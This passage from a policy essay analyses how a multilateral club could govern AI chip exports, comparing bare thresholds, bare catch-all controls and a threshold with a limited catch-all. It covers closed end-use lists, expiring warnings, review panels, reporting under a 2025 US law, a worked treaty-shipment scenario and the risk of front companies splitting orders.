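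American policy debates have favored tiers. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommended sorting countries into tiers and using chips as leverage in deals with undecided states. According to Fudan University, BIS was considering a rule in March 2026 that would tie licenses to the amount of computing power a company wanted, but withdrew the rule before issuing it. TrendForce's *U.S. Reportedly Mulls Tiered AI Chip Export Rules* (2026) relays a Reuters report that foreign governments might have had to invest in American data centers or give security assurances to get 200,000 chips or more. An investment doesn't show how the chips will be used, so a buyer's government could fairly regard it as a price.

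A club that relied only on thresholds would have the problem BIS had with the H20. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that chip controls rest on the assumption that somebody can stop restricted buyers from combining weaker chips, but provide no way to do it. So a club would probably want a catch-all, and its members would have to decide how much to limit their own officials' discretion in applying it.

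### Limiting what the catch-all covers

Members could begin with a closed list of prohibited end uses, so that an official who wants to stop an unlisted chip has to cite a use on the list. The EU's Article 4 already works this way. Members would easily agree to list chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, but agreeing on cyberattacks would be much harder because several likely members carry them out.

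For AI training, the list could set a numerical limit instead of naming a prohibited purpose. Scher and colleagues' draft presumes that anyone who exceeds its training limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence, so inspectors don't have to prove intent. The draft cites the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, as an example of how a numerical limit prevents arguments about wording.

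The drawback of a closed list is that it doesn't cover a new danger until the members agree to add it, and in a club that works by consensus, any single member can block the addition. Governments that fear this will want a vague final item such as "other threats to security", which would make the list open-ended.

A quantity floor would protect small orders by barring officials from using the catch-all when an end user's aggregate TPP, counted across its corporate group and linked sites, is below a stated level. The floor would bind officials as well as exporters, unlike the American limit of 12 million TPP, which BIS can override by letter. It shouldn't apply where the concern is weapons of mass destruction, because a nerve-agent laboratory might need only a few chips.

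Any fixed floor will become outdated, and people disagree about whether it should rise or fall. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), objecting to a bill in Congress, warned that the bill would "codify and freeze already outdated technical performance thresholds", which implies that limits should rise as chips improve. Scher and colleagues cite a trend in which the computation needed for a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, 12 million TPP could do in two years what takes 108 million today, which implies that limits should fall. The club could review the floor every year and let buyers finish orders they had already placed.

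Members could also publish a list of red flags and promise that a seller which resolves them all won't be treated as knowing of a prohibited use, though officials could still warn the seller directly. Buyers would know from the list which documents to prepare. Brockmann recommends that the Australia Group publish guidance on good practice, which could include a list like this. Flags that compare two facts, such as a buyer's order and its power supply, are harder to avoid than a single number like BIS's old transistor count.

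### Making officials explain and renew a refusal

When a member refuses a license or warns a seller against a sale, it could send a letter explaining why to the buyer's government within a month. The letter should name the listed end use, state whether the doubt concerns the buyer or possible diversion, and explain what evidence would change the decision. The main risk is that the buyer's government passes the letter to the buyer, or is itself running the suspected weapons program.

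A warning to one company could expire after 180 days unless the members add the chip or the buyer to a published list. Under this rule, the H20 restriction of 9 April 2025 would have lapsed on 6 October unless BIS had written a threshold that covered the chip. Similarly, the draft by Scher and colleagues lets its technical director change some limits immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the United States and China both approve it.

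If warnings expire unless the club agrees to a listing, and listing requires consensus, one member could make every warning lapse by delaying agreement. The Australia Group sometimes amends its lists between meetings through what Brockmann calls a silence procedure, in which a proposal passes if nobody objects by a deadline. This is faster, but one member can still block a proposal. A better fallback would let the member that issued the warning keep it in force on a national list, published under its own name.

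Members could apply a no-undercut rule to catch-all denials, which the Australia Group's rule excludes, and to warnings. One official's mistake would then count against an honest buyer with every supplier.

Some members may also lack the means to act on a shared warning. CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority* finds that American allies often have no equivalent of the Entity List, though they can generally introduce some chip controls. Members that do act would give up sales based on another government's evidence. Park (2026) argues in *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work* that an allied system will last only if the United States offsets the uneven costs to its partners.

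The hardest safeguard to negotiate would be a review panel that includes people from non-member states. The panel could check whether a government's reasons fit the closed list and whether its officials met their deadlines. It could also ask the government to reconsider, though few governments would let it overrule them. Scher and colleagues' draft offers a partial model, since it allows the two leading powers to invite other members into their deliberations and share sensitive information with them. Extending that to non-members would require security clearances and a rule that nobody reviews a case involving their own country.

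### Reporting decisions: the 2025 US law

Public statistics would let outsiders see whether members use the catch-all rarely. The U.S. *Maintaining American Superiority by Improving Export Control Transparency Act* (2025) is a partial precedent. It requires the Secretary of Commerce to report every year to one committee in each house of Congress on license applications for certain foreign companies. For each application, the report gives the applicant, the item, the end user and its location, the estimated value, the submission date and the decision. It also includes the results of end-use checks and overall totals. The first report was due by 19 August 2026.

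Morrison Foerster (2025) note that Congress could already request this information, so the law mainly makes it arrive faster and more regularly. As a model for a club, it has several gaps:

- It covers only companies that are in a D:5 country and on either the Entity List or a separate list of military end users. A refused buyer in Malaysia would not appear.
- It requires the decision but not the reasons.
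- It requires the submission date but not the decision date, so Congress can't use the required data to work out how long applicants waited.
- It leaves out sales that a company dropped after an "is informed" letter.

The law exempts everything except the totals from public disclosure, and it doesn't require the department to publish the totals. The Secretary must also omit anything that could jeopardize an ongoing investigation. A club could keep these protections for individual cases and still publish the number of warnings and refusals for each end use on its list, though this would take some staff time.

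### A promised shipment under three systems

Suppose a treaty promises a developing state 10 million TPP of computing power, or about 630 H200s, for a public research center. Current proposals come close to this. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) calls for controlled flows of computing power across borders to narrow the technology gap. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) recommends giving developing countries access to public computing facilities, with "transparent eligibility criteria and independent review".

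The state orders the chips from a company in a club member country. Shortly before the chips ship, that country's officials hear that a local firm with military customers has asked to use the center.

Under a **bare threshold**, the club requires a license only if an end user will have more than 12 million TPP. This order is smaller, so the chips ship. They would ship even if the firm designed nerve agents, because officials have no power to stop an order below the threshold.

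Under a bare catch-all, officials in a member country can tell a seller that the chips may be intended for "a use of concern", and the seller cancels the order. The member can truthfully say that it has refused no license, because nobody applied for one. The buyer state can try a seller in another country, whose officials may not have heard of the warning or may repeat it. The buyer is still entitled to the computing power under the treaty, but nobody has to explain the delay or end it.

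**A threshold with a limited catch-all.** Below 12 million TPP, officials can act only if they suspect a listed weapons use, not merely because a firm has military customers. If they suspect weapons work, they have to give the state's government written reasons within a month, and the warning expires after 180 days unless the members list the firm. Meanwhile, the member has to provide the same computing power from a monitored data center in its own territory.

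The outcome depends on what the firm really wants:

| The firm's purpose | Bare threshold | Bare catch-all | Threshold with limited catch-all |
|---|---|---|---|
| A commercial chatbot, with no sign of weapons work | Chips ship | Order may stall indefinitely | Chips ship |
| Medical research that officials mistake for weapons work | Chips ship | Order may stall indefinitely | State rents computing power until the chips ship |
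| Nerve agents | Chips ship, and the firm can use them | Officials stop the order | Chips ship once the state shuts the firm out; until then it rents |

Under the combined system, the promise holds in all three cases, but only if the promised amount is below the floor. If the treaty promised 20 million TPP, the state could count on at most 12 million and would need a license for the rest. The treaty must also promise computing power rather than particular chips, so that a member can stop a shipment without breaking the promise. Rented access is a poorer substitute, because the supplier can switch it off and may be able to see who is using it.

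The deadlines matter as much as the right to reasons. Belfield notes that AI chips become outdated within years or even months. A state that won its case after two years would receive chips with the promised TPP, but its competitors would already be using newer ones.

None of this would help if the treaty let members suspend the promise whenever they judged that their security required it. Governments usually insist on such a clause, and it would restore the bare catch-all. Negotiators could limit this effect by applying the same closed list and deadlines to the security clause.

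### What evaders and spies could learn

One objection is that published limits show evaders where to stop, and the A800, H800 and H20 chips are good evidence for it. With a floor of 12 million TPP, 20 front companies could each stay below it by buying 750 H200s, and together they would hold 15,000. Written reasons can also expose an informant.

Keeping the limit secret would not help much against front companies, because a smuggler can find it by placing orders of different sizes and seeing which go through. Secrecy would also keep an honest hospital from planning around the limit. The club would do better to make it risky for smugglers to stay below the limit. Belfield suggests random audits to catch diversion, since a large training run needs so many chips that an evader has to escape notice repeatedly. If each of the 20 front companies had a 10 percent chance of an audit, inspectors would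 have an 88 percent chance of visiting at least one, though they would still have to recognize it as a front.

The danger to intelligence sources is harder to address. A proposed amendment on chipmaking equipment (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would allow a report to Congress to include a classified annex. Similarly, the buyer's government could receive a short statement of the conclusion, while cleared members of the review panel read the evidence.

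In some cases, stating even the conclusion would reveal too much. If only three people knew that a laboratory was working on nerve agents, and the refusal letter mentioned nerve agents, the laboratory would know that one of them had talked. The club would have to let members delay giving their reasons in such cases, perhaps for six months at a time with the panel's consent. A member that delayed its reasons for most refusals would be running a bare catch-all again, so the club should publish how often each member asks for a delay.
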